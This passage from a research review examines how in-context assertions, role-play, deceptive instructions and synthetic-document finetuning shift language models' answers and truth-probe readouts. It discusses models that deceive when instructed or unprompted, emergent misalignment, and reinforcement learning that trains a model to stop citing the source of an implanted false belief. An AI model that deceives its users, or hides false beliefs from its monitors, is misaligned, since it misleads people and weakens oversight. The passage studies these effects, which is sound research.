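$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose the pattern is to answer as though Paris were the capital of Italy, and the model starts strongly against it. With the invented values $b=-8$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.4$ and no steering, the formula gives these results:

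| False assertions | Log odds | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.0 | 0.03% |
| 1 | −7.0 | 0.09% |
| 4 | −5.7 | 0.3% |
| 8 | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 16 | −2.7 | 6.2% |
| 32 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 4.1 | 98.4% |

A researcher who looked only at answers would see little change over the first eight assertions and then a rapid switch, from 22% at 24 assertions to 76% at 40. But the first assertion adds 1.0 to the log odds, while the thirty-second adds only 0.15. The switch looks sudden because probabilities near zero barely change, even when the log odds are moving steadily. Halving the prior to $b=-4$ would lower the crossover from 32 assertions to about 10.

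This seems to conflict with the results of Jeripity Venkata, in which Claude and GPT-5.5 followed a single false sentence almost every time. The formula can fit those results, but only if $c$ is something like "answer from the document", which a chat model may favour from the start. The prior would then reflect how the model interprets the question rather than how firmly it holds a fact about Paris.

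### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" and measured the probability of "Yes" and "No". They varied the number of examples in the prompt from 0 to 128. In each example, the assistant answered in line with one of five personas, including a psychopathic one, a narcissistic one and one that believes life has no meaning.

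The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, on data not used for fitting, averaged 0.98 across the five personas. It was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. In another task, where the prompts gave sentences about finance the wrong sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96.

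The fits are impressive for a formula with four free parameters, but the test was fairly easy. The left-out data came from steering strengths next to ones used in the fitting, over the same range of context lengths, so predicting it mostly meant interpolating between known curves. The formula was also fitted to averages over 100 prompts, which can look smooth even if individual prompts switch abruptly at different points.

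An average can also hide an effect. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports that GPT-4's truthfulness became much less consistent after ten question-and-answer pairs with low truthfulness, although its mean score changed little. The context hardly affected the other models in that test.

All these measurements are of the models' answers. Bigelow and colleagues use "belief" for a quantity inferred from output probabilities, and did not apply a truth probe. Their tasks also don't involve stored facts, since whether a model would endorse a ruthless statement depends largely on how its developers trained it to behave. It is not yet known whether a truth probe's logit rises steadily with each assertion, as the log odds do in the formula.

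### Longer debates and longer reading

Larger models also change their positions during more ordinary use. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question before and after a task that filled its context. In debates and persuasion sessions, two models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that an assistant might refuse on safety grounds. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political figure before answering 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control.

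The researchers also had the models choose between actions, such as which tool to use, where each option implied a position. They used another model, GPT-5-mini, to classify which position each choice reflected. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers sessions that used factual information to persuade.

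| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 |

More context did not always have more effect. Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions early and then changed them little, while their actions kept changing. Conservative texts generally had more effect the longer the models read. Progressive texts usually had an effect early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

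Geng and colleagues also masked the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers. When it was given only the ten most relevant sentences, it changed 77% of its answers, and with only the top 50 it changed 90%. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information, but it seems more likely that the texts contain much more persuasive material than is needed to change the answers, so either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text is enough.

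The study measures answers and actions and leaves internal representations to future work. Moral and political questions also lack the settled answers that factual questions have, so a model may change its position on them more easily than its answer about the capital of France. Part of GPT-5's large shift may come from its debating partner, Claude, which often refused the safety requests and so helped convince GPT-5 that they were harmful.

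### One wrong example among eight

The number of assertions is not all that matters. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that a single false assertion among many true ones can have more than a small effect. They gave four small Llama and Qwen models a few worked examples of an unnamed arithmetic operation and asked them to apply it to new numbers. In a second task, the models had to learn the meanings of invented words. One example in each prompt followed the wrong rule.

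One wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 in the arithmetic task. The models still did worse when seven correct examples surrounded the wrong one. In the arithmetic task, 81% of the answers that Qwen3-4B changed from right to wrong used the operation from the wrong example. All the examples were equally informative, but the size of the effect also depended on the wrong example's position, which a formula that gives each example equal weight can't explain.

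Jiao and colleagues also measured activations, using a linear probe for each possible operation. With one wrong example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operation, most prominently in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed the two competing only in late layers. In the latest layer they report, one wrong example lowered the correct operation's probability from 0.53 with clean examples to 0.39 and raised the wrong operation's from 0 to 0.22. The model can therefore represent two incompatible rules at once.

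Switching off a few attention heads that responded strongly to the wrong example improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, but by less than 2% in Qwen3-4B, so these heads explain only part of the problem. The probes identify arithmetic operations, not truth. Jiao and colleagues also chose tasks on which the models perform at chance without examples, so the wrong example contradicts only other parts of the prompt. The result suggests that one well-placed correction in a long conversation about Paris might have more influence than its share of the text, though the experiment did not test this on facts.

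### Repeating one false fact

No published experiment appears to repeat one false fact a varying number of times while reading a truth probe. Lampinen and colleagues followed the readout turn by turn, but every turn also added new content. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) repeats a single statement in a simulated social media feed that a model reads over several rounds, but it asks the model to rate claims from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) rather than reading a truth probe.

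The missing experiment would be simple to run. A prompt could assert "Paris is the capital of Italy" between 0 and 64 times, with a harmless sentence repeated equally often as a control. A truth probe would score complete test sentences about Paris and about unrelated facts. If the model accumulates evidence for the claim, the scores for the Paris sentences should start to change well before the answer does. If it is learning that the text is unreliable, the scores for unrelated true sentences should fall as well. If attention heads are merely copying "Italy", the answer could change while the scores for all the test sentences stay the same.

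## What the truth readout shows when a model speaks in character

A model can also say something false because it is playing a character who believed it. A model speaking as Charles Darwin in 1882 may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, an invisible medium that physicists no longer believe exists. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether such a role changes only the model's words or also the scores that a truth probe gives to the character's beliefs. Their Darwin prompt describes his era, his manner and the limits of his knowledge, but it doesn't assert the aether or any other outdated theory, so the conflict with stored facts comes from the role itself. In the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, by contrast, the assistant's own replies asserted the false claims.

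### Period beliefs and matched falsehoods

The study has 15 characters, of which ten are historical people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed ("period beliefs" here) and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected ("matched falsehoods"). Because both kinds are false, a probe that tracks only present-day truth should score them similarly whatever role the model plays.

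The probe is a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, without chat formatting. It reads the last token of a test statement placed in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statement in the assistant's turn, where it would be the model's own.

The probe reads layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. With chat formatting, it still ranks ordinary true statements above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen. At Llama's layers 24 to 30 it falls to chance, which matters because several of the more detailed Llama results come from layer 30.

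To compare models, they rescale the raw score $s$ using the average scores of known false and known true statements, $m_F$ and $m_T$:

$$c = \frac{s - m_F}{m_T - m_F}$$

An average false statement then scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. The probe lift is the change in $c$ after training, so a lift of +0.05 is one twentieth of the distance between the two averages.

### Giving a model a character

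The lightest methods don't change the model's weights. One is a system prompt that names the character. Another puts up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, written in the first person, without naming the person. Persona finetuning trains the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and then trains the model on self-descriptions written as the character.

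For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions.

The models took on the roles. A judge model rated all of Llama's answers about its identity as in character when Llama was given a system prompt, and 98.4% after persona finetuning. Failure to play the role therefore can't explain a truth readout that hardly changes.

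The table shows the probe lift alongside two behavioural tests. In the first, the model has already asserted a false claim and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The second measures how often the model's answer to a related question fits the claim. Each cell gives Llama's result, then Qwen's.

| Training | Probe lift | Defended the claim (%) | Related answer fitted the claim (%) |
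|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 / +0.04 | 14.2 / 17.3 | 34.5 / 26.4 |
| Character training | +0.124 / +0.089 | 62.3 / 41.6 | 70.1 / 53.8 |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 / +0.15 | 56 / 43 | 82 / – |

After persona finetuning, Llama's period beliefs (outdated theories the character would have accepted) scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, compared with 0.86 for true statements the character would also have accepted. The period beliefs must have started at about 0.38, so the probe scored them higher than average falsehoods even before finetuning, which raised their score only slightly. The finetuned model defended true statements 64.9% of the time and period beliefs 14.2% of the time. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking in character.

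The table's lifts for character training seem to measure something different from the other lifts, because they match an appendix's figures for the difference between period beliefs and matched falsehoods. The Llama figure comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the difference is +0.201 with a probe retrained on the finished model and only +0.04 with the original probe. Keeping the original probe's direction but recalibrating it on the finished model gives +0.39. The period beliefs rose relative to the matched falsehoods each time, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the probe and scale.

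The behavioural evidence is clearer. Character-trained Llama was 37.5 percentage points more likely than the base model to deny modern truths that its character could not have known.

### How a gap of +0.86 fits with shallow role-play

Sturgeon and colleagues describe prompting and in-context role-play as shallow. Yet they also report that both methods favour period beliefs over matched falsehoods, for all 15 characters, by +0.86 with a system prompt and +0.46 with 32 examples (Llama, layer 56). Writing $\Delta$ for the change in average score once the model has its role, the gap is

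$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{period beliefs}} - \Delta_{\text{matched falsehoods}}$$

The gap can be positive even when both scores fall, as happened here. At layer 30, a breakdown by statement type shows that the system prompt lowered the scores of period beliefs by 0.91 and matched falsehoods by 1.88, a gap of +0.97. Scores for true statements from the character's era fell by 1.61. The probe is unreliable at that layer, so these numbers are better as an illustration than as evidence, but Qwen shows the same pattern at layer 24, where the probe works well. The role left period beliefs scoring higher than matched falsehoods but did not move them towards "true".

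The units also make the gaps look larger than they are. The +0.86 and +0.46 appear to be differences in raw probe scores, which don't run from 0 to 1. For Qwen with 32 examples, the raw gap is +1.18 and the calibrated gap is +0.033. Sturgeon and colleagues give no calibrated gap for Llama's prompts, but the gap from character training, which is +0.56 raw and about +0.04 calibrated on the original probe, allows a rough conversion. At that rate, the system prompt's gap would be about 0.06 of the distance from false to true, and the gap from 32 examples would be about 0.03.

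Both findings can hold, because when a model plays Darwin, the probe scores the aether claim slightly but fairly consistently higher than a falsehood Darwin would have rejected, yet still scores both well below true statements. The raw gap is also a poor measure of how deeply a model has taken on a character. It is larger for persona finetuning (+0.93) than for character training (+0.56), although character-trained Llama defends period beliefs more than four times as often.

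### More examples and the control texts

Llama answered questions about its identity in character more often when it was given more biographical examples. The average rate rose from 0.3% of answers with four examples to 25.1% with ten and 50.4% with 32. The rate also varied widely by character. At the upper end, Llama adopted famous characters in 80% to 100% of its answers, while it adopted some obscure ones in none.

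At layer 30, the gap between period beliefs and matched falsehoods was +0.88 with both 10 and 32 examples, even though adoption doubled. If this readout were reliable, the result would conflict with the idea that each example adds evidence to a single internal estimate. The study reports no such series at layer 56, so we don't know whether more examples would eventually move a reliable readout.

The control texts raise a further doubt about what the gap measures. Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the biographical examples with facts from other characters' lives, or with encyclopaedia-style facts of similar length on neutral subjects:

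| Text in the context | Gap in Llama (layer 30) | Gap in Qwen (layer 24) |
|---|---|---|
| The character's own biography | +0.88 | +1.18 |
| Facts from other characters' lives | +0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts copied from Wikipedia | +0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model | +0.33 | −2.24 |

In Llama, other people's biographies produced three quarters of the effect. The researchers suggest that biographical facts in general make historical views more likely, and that the right person's biography adds a little more. In Qwen, only the character's own biography produced a positive gap. This seems to be better evidence for an effect of the role than Llama's result, but Darwin's shift of +1.18 is still weak evidence, because one set of neutral facts, about Antarctica, moved Qwen's gap almost twice as far in the opposite direction.

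It seems unlikely that the truth probe merely detects what the character would say. If it did, its direction should resemble that of a probe trained to tell period beliefs from matched falsehoods. That second probe is 95.2% accurate, but its direction is almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003).

### Emergent misalignment moves some claims and not others

The +0.28 increase for emergent misalignment averages two categories of false statements: denial of atrocities such as the Holocaust (+0.29) and praise for the people responsible (+0.27). Llama's score rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories but only 0.01 for simple falsehoods such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", so the readout still reflected what the model had learned about plain facts.

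The 56% defence rate covers false claims from all 13 categories, including the simple ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the misaligned models defended claims at high rates in every category, and that the categories with the largest lifts were not reliably the ones defended most. A misaligned model may therefore defend the claim about Paris and Germany when challenged, even though the probe scores it almost exactly as before. Defending a claim and scoring it as true are different effects of the same training, and the summary figures of 56% and +0.28 make them look more closely linked than they are.

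Many of the other test statements express moral positions, such as that torture is a legitimate way to get information. The researchers labelled the decent position "true" and its opposite "false". A higher score for such a statement may reflect approval of the position, which is harder to compare with a change in a stored fact.

Retraining the probe doesn't explain the lift. Misalignment training changed Llama's truth direction (the original and retrained probes have a cosine of 0.58), but the original probe shows a larger lift for atrocity denial (+0.48) than the retrained one (+0.29). The amount of training doesn't fully explain it either. When the researchers trained Llama on about 7,000 in-character answers from Ada Lovelace, the readout for period beliefs rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for atrocity claims after the same amount of misalignment training. With 4,000 examples on Qwen,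 however, the lift was slightly larger for the character (+0.07) than for misalignment training (+0.03). Sturgeon and colleagues propose that the difference is between playing a role and absorbing a worldview, but the evidence for this is much stronger in the larger model, Llama.

### Instructions to answer deceptively

Playing Darwin gives a model a viewpoint from which the aether is real, but an instruction to lie gives it no such viewpoint, and to follow that instruction reliably it has to work out the right answer and avoid it. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that instructions to lie change a model's activations considerably.

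Models had to label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." as true or false. The prompt described the model as an honest assistant, as a dishonest one that should label the statement incorrectly, or simply as an assistant. On plain affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97.1% of the time with the honest prompt and 10.3% with the dishonest one. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the figures were 97.9% and 15.9%. Other models followed the dishonest instruction less often, and Mistral-7B was still right 92.2% of the time with that prompt.

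Long and colleagues trained two kinds of probe at every layer of Llama and Gemma, using the last token before the model's answer. One was a logistic regression. The other, TTPD, separates truth from whether the sentence is negated, and was usually more accurate. Both were near chance in the first few layers. The table gives TTPD's accuracy at the layers the researchers single out.

| Model and layer | Honest prompt | Neutral prompt | Deceptive prompt |
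|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 82.6% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 82.5% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal remains under the deceptive instruction and that later layers change the model's answer. The first conclusion is reasonable, because a probe can still separate true statements from false ones. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, using the answer that prompt called for as the label. "Tokyo is in Japan" is therefore labeled "True" under the honest prompt and "False" under the deceptive one. Reversing every label reverses a logistic regression's direction, from $w$ to $-w$, and leaves its accuracy unchanged. The accuracies therefore can't show whether true statements lie on the same side of the boundary under both prompts.

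A better test would train the probe under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. Lampinen and colleagues did something close to this in their "opposite day" experiment, where their simple probe's scores reversed.

The evidence for a large change comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Long and colleagues averaged these features over all the statements under each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the averages for the honest and deceptive prompts moved sharply apart between layers 10 and 16, while those for the honest and neutral prompts stayed close (cosine similarity above 0.95). In Gemma, the main change came from layer 16 onward. Some features were active almost only under one of the prompts.

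These averages include both true and false statements. If the deceptive instruction made the model represent true statements as it had represented false ones, and vice versa, the average over a dataset that is half true and half false would stay about the same. The shift must therefore contain something else, perhaps a representation of the instruction to be dishonest. A monitor could still use that, but the shift is weak evidence that the truth representation itself has flipped.

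The disagreement with the persona study may also come from probing different positions. Long and colleagues probed the token that produces the answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed the end of the test statement, before any reply begins. An instruction could change the activations much more at the answering token than at the end of the statement. Neither study measured both positions under the same prompt.

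### Judging the same answer in a fresh context

Another way to test whether a model treats its answer as false is to remove the role and have the model judge the answer again. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash in *Confidently Deceptive*. The judgements are the models' own reports, so this is a check on behaviour, not a readout from activations.

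Each model first answered under an instruction to be factually incorrect and rated the chance that its answer was correct, on a ten-step scale from 0.05 to 0.95. The researchers then showed the same model only the question and answer in a new conversation and asked it to rate the answer again. The table gives the average ratings from the original and new conversations, for answers that a separate monitoring model had classed as deceptive.

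| Test | Qwen | GPT-OSS | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThoughtCrime (ethical choices) | 0.062 / 0.050 | 0.050 / 0.052 | 0.086 / 0.207 |
| DeceptionBench (pressure to mislead) | 0.065 / 0.206 | 0.056 / 0.133 | 0.086 / 0.225 |
| MASK (known facts and disinformation) | 0.062 / 0.072 | 0.056 / 0.182 | 0.087 / 0.177 |

We should expect low ratings in the fresh conversation, since the instruction is gone and a prompt doesn't change the weights. The ratings were also low in the original conversation, while the model was giving the false answer. That would be stronger evidence that the model kept track of the truth while it complied, but the prompt had just told it to be incorrect, and it may have repeated this back.

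Some of Qwen's ratings suggest an echo. The monitor did not class some of its answers to the falsehood prompts as deceptive. With the instruction present, average ratings for groups of these answers ranged from 0.06 to 0.57, and they rose to between 0.47 and 0.94 when the instruction was removed.

Some scenarios led the models to mislead even though no one had asked for a false answer, and an echo can't explain those cases. On MASK, Qwen's readout for these deceptive answers averaged 0.248 in the original conversation and 0.160 in a fresh one, compared with 0.770 for its other answers in a fresh conversation. The result was much less clear for GLM on DeceptionBench, where the readout averaged 0.585 for deceptive answers in the original conversation and 0.555 in a fresh one, compared with 0.813 for the others.

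The method of questioning matters here too. Asad and colleagues also measured the probability that a model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. For Qwen, this probability broadly agreed with the ratings. For GLM, it was higher, between 0.565 and 0.890 on deceptive answers that it had rated between 0.166 and 0.555.

In a supplementary test, Asad and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to test whether a model recognizes deception without being asked about it. The probes recovered this signal with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but they found no evidence that it was active while the model was writing its answer. A model that calls its answer false in a fresh conversation may therefore have recognized that it was false only when rereading it.

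## Claims placed in the prompt compared with claims trained into the weights

A false claim in the prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the stored fact is still there to recover, but training on the claim can overwrite that fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted the same false claims both ways and compared their belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim works like a fact from the model's original training. A claim counts as deep if it influences tasks that involve it only indirectly, survives scrutiny and argument, and produces activations that resemble those of true statements.

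Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 24 false claims, each with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues sorted the claims by how strongly they conflict with what the model knows:

| Category | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
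| Events before the training cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Events after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

The claim "Paris is the capital of Italy" would count as egregious. Claims about events after the training cutoff contradict no stored fact. The unmodified model also often favoured the false versions, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. High scores on these post-cutoff claims are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a conflict with what it knows.

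For the prompted version of each claim, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. To edit the weights directly, they used AlphaEdit, which replaces the object linked to a subject, such as changing the best temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. The third method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true. They used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

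### Using a false claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models used implanted claims in practical tasks. If the claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and SDF models both used their false claims at high rates in these tasks, except when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit often implanted only one consequence of a claim, and the edited models mostly behaved as they had before the edit.

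The prompted models gave up false claims much more easily than the SDF models did. One claim was that Kansas voters had approved an August 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, which they had actually rejected. The prompted model answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the system prompt also told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, it gave the true result. It also corrected the claim when the researchers attributed the false answer to another model and asked what was wrong with it. The SDF model repeated the false result in both tests.

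SDF models also mostly held their position through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Extra reasoning made little difference either. In tests, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

Training did not always remove the stored fact, however. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. SDF models also accepted the true version fairly often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of it. For most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the false version had a similar effect on the unmodified model. Among the ways of presenting a false account in context, a search result had the most effect and a system prompt the least, which may partly explain why prompted claims fail under challenge.

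### The truth probe on prompted claims

A truth probe makes prompted claims look much more like knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression on layer 35 of Llama, at the last token, using 200 true and false answers to general multiple-choice questions. The probe also worked well on the simple statements from Marks and Tegmark. They then wrote questions about each implanted claim, with one answer that fitted the claim and one the real fact, and scored both answers with the probe.

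They measured how often the probe's classifications were reversed. In the Paris example, a reversal would mean the probe classified "Italy" as true and "France" as false. Unlike a margin or AUROC, this measure can change when both scores rise or fall by the same amount.

Except for the most egregious claims, the probe often classified false claims as true and the original facts as false, for both prompted and SDF claims. A well-written system prompt was therefore enough to reverse the truth readout without changing the weights. But the prompted model abandoned claims like the one about Kansas when the researchers asked it to scrutinise them. The readout can therefore be reversed even when the model still stores the original fact and one further instruction can bring it back.

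The character prompts that Sturgeon and colleagues tested barely changed their probe's readings, perhaps because those prompts don't state the false claims. The system prompts here, by contrast, contain the most persuasive arguments for the claims that Claude could write.

The introduction to *Believe It or Not* describes the representations of prompted claims as distinct from those of genuine knowledge, and concludes that the model "knows" the claims are false. That description fits a second experiment, in which Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The standard probe, however, mostly classified plausible prompted claims as true.

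For that experiment they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with implanted falsehoods labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining topic. They included true implanted facts to keep the probe from just detecting that a fact had been implanted. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed some SDF claims about recent events, including all those from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

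A standard probe tests whether a prompted claim falls on the true side of a boundary learned from ordinary facts, while an adversarial probe tests whether anything distinguishes the claim from the truth. The researchers acknowledge that such a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. They examined one adversarial probe and found that part of its signal came from features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, and part from features that respond to how normal a text seems.

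Plausibility affects training as well as prompting. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in how deeply SDF implanted it, on most measures. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this less well. For contextual claims, this suggests sorting test facts by the model's probabilities before comparing readouts, because an average over easy and hard claims could hide the cases in which the stored fact survives.

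### Worked examples and instructions to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also tried many-shot prompting, which fills the context with example exchanges. They put the description of the false world in the system prompt, followed by 20 questions with answers. Eight answers supported the false claim, and the other 12 were true answers about other subjects, included to keep the model generally truthful. The examples worked better than the description alone, but less well than the best of Claude's system prompts. All the prompting methods were less effective than SDF, especially for egregious claims.

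The test shows that eight false answers attributed to the model itself can affect its answers less than one persuasive passage. Because the number of false answers stayed at eight, the test doesn't show how much each additional one contributes. It also compared only the model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the examples would have moved a truth probe further than they moved the output.

Another prompt told the model to pretend that the false claim was true and answer accordingly. The model did this well on direct questions, but much less well when it also had to scrutinise its reasoning. Direct questions alone would have shown little difference between pretending and believing. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, a pretending model gave false answers far less often than an SDF model did, at least for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff.

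The instruction also mattered during training. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. By contrast, a notice at the top of each training document that its contents were false weakened only egregious claims. The researchers suggest that an instruction to pretend confines the false claim to a role and leaves the model's answers outside that role unaffected.

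### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

SDF needs a separate training run for every claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat any claim in its prompt as knowledge, a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. Each training example started with a false fact inside a special tag, followed by a document written as if the fact were true. At test time, the tag held a fact the model had not been trained on.

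Their main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source anywhere, including in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about held-out facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Nearly three quarters of that increase came with the first 100 facts. After that, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.10 to the rate. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that do cite it. The held-out facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, about 0.16 with 100 training facts and 0.6 with 4,000.

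Part of the improvement comes from models learning not to cite the prompt. In one test, the original Qwen acted on the tagged claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims in about 90% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the larger model was mostly following the tag.

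The prompt-conditioned model came close to ordinary SDF on estimates and on questions about a claim's consequences. It did worse on practical tasks and on questions that assumed the true fact. In conversations where the user objected twice, the original model maintained the false claim 0.6% of the time, compared with 47% for the prompt-conditioned model.

To reduce citing further, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or system prompt, even in its reasoning. The model then kept the claim through both objections 55% of the time. But this training rewards nearly the same behavior that the belief rate measures, so a higher belief rate afterward is weak evidence of deeper belief. They acknowledge that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before, so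 they also read its activations.

### The Jacobian lens and the falsity count

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues developed, refines the logit lens. Before decoding a middle layer's vector, it translates the vector into the form that the last layer uses, because middle layers can represent the same content differently. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. At layer $l$, the lens uses a fitted matrix $J_l$ that approximates how small changes to the residual stream vector $h_l$ affect the final one. The scores for the words in the vocabulary are then

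$$z_l = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

Here, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix $W_U$. If $J_l$ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the ordinary logit lens with that rescaling. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the $J_l$ matrices on 24 short texts, using the original Qwen3-8B.

They then counted words that suggest falsity. Their list has 15 English terms, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese terms, because Qwen's decoded activations include both languages. At each token and layer, they took the ten highest-scoring vocabulary items and counted how many were on the list. If $z_l^t$ holds the scores at token $t$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the list, the count over $T$ tokens is

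$$F_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\mathrm{top}_{10}(z_l^t)\cap\mathcal{F}\right|$$

For example, counts of 2, 0, 1 and 0 at four tokens give an average of 0.75. The main figures are averages over many facts and over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36 layers. The table shows the results just after the tag closes, when the model has read the whole claim but not yet the user's question.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average falsity count |
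|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF model | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF model | A false fact it did not train on | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned model | True | 0.010 |

Placing a false claim in the prompt did not make the original model process it like a true one. Words for "false" appeared in the middle layers as soon as the claim ended, but hardly ever after a true fact in the same tag, so the tag can't explain the difference.

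Falsity words also appeared in the readouts during replies that accepted the claim, well above the level with no fact in the prompt. This is the study's closest example of an output that follows a false claim while the activations mark it as false. But the original model usually rejected the claims, so Sutradhar and Roger gave it replies written by the prompt-conditioned model and read its activations as it processed them. Counting only cases in which the original model accepted the claim on its own would give better evidence.

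The near-zero counts after training are harder to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the prompt-conditioned model doesn't represent the tagged fact as false. They fitted a new lens to each trained model and got similar results, so an outdated lens is probably not the explanation. But the lens finds words that an activation makes more likely in the output. An editing step had removed doubts and references to the true fact from the training documents, and training on such documents could suppress words like "false" without changing how the model represents truth.

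Some evidence supports that explanation. When a false statement appeared in the system prompt without the tag, the original model's count of falsity words was 1.74, while the trained models' counts were only 0.31 to 0.34. Training had reduced these words even where nothing called for the model to accept the claim. The count also did not predict which individual claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend against objections (a rank correlation of 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the relationship was moderate, and the model defended claims with higher counts less often.

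### Why a probe and a falsity count can disagree

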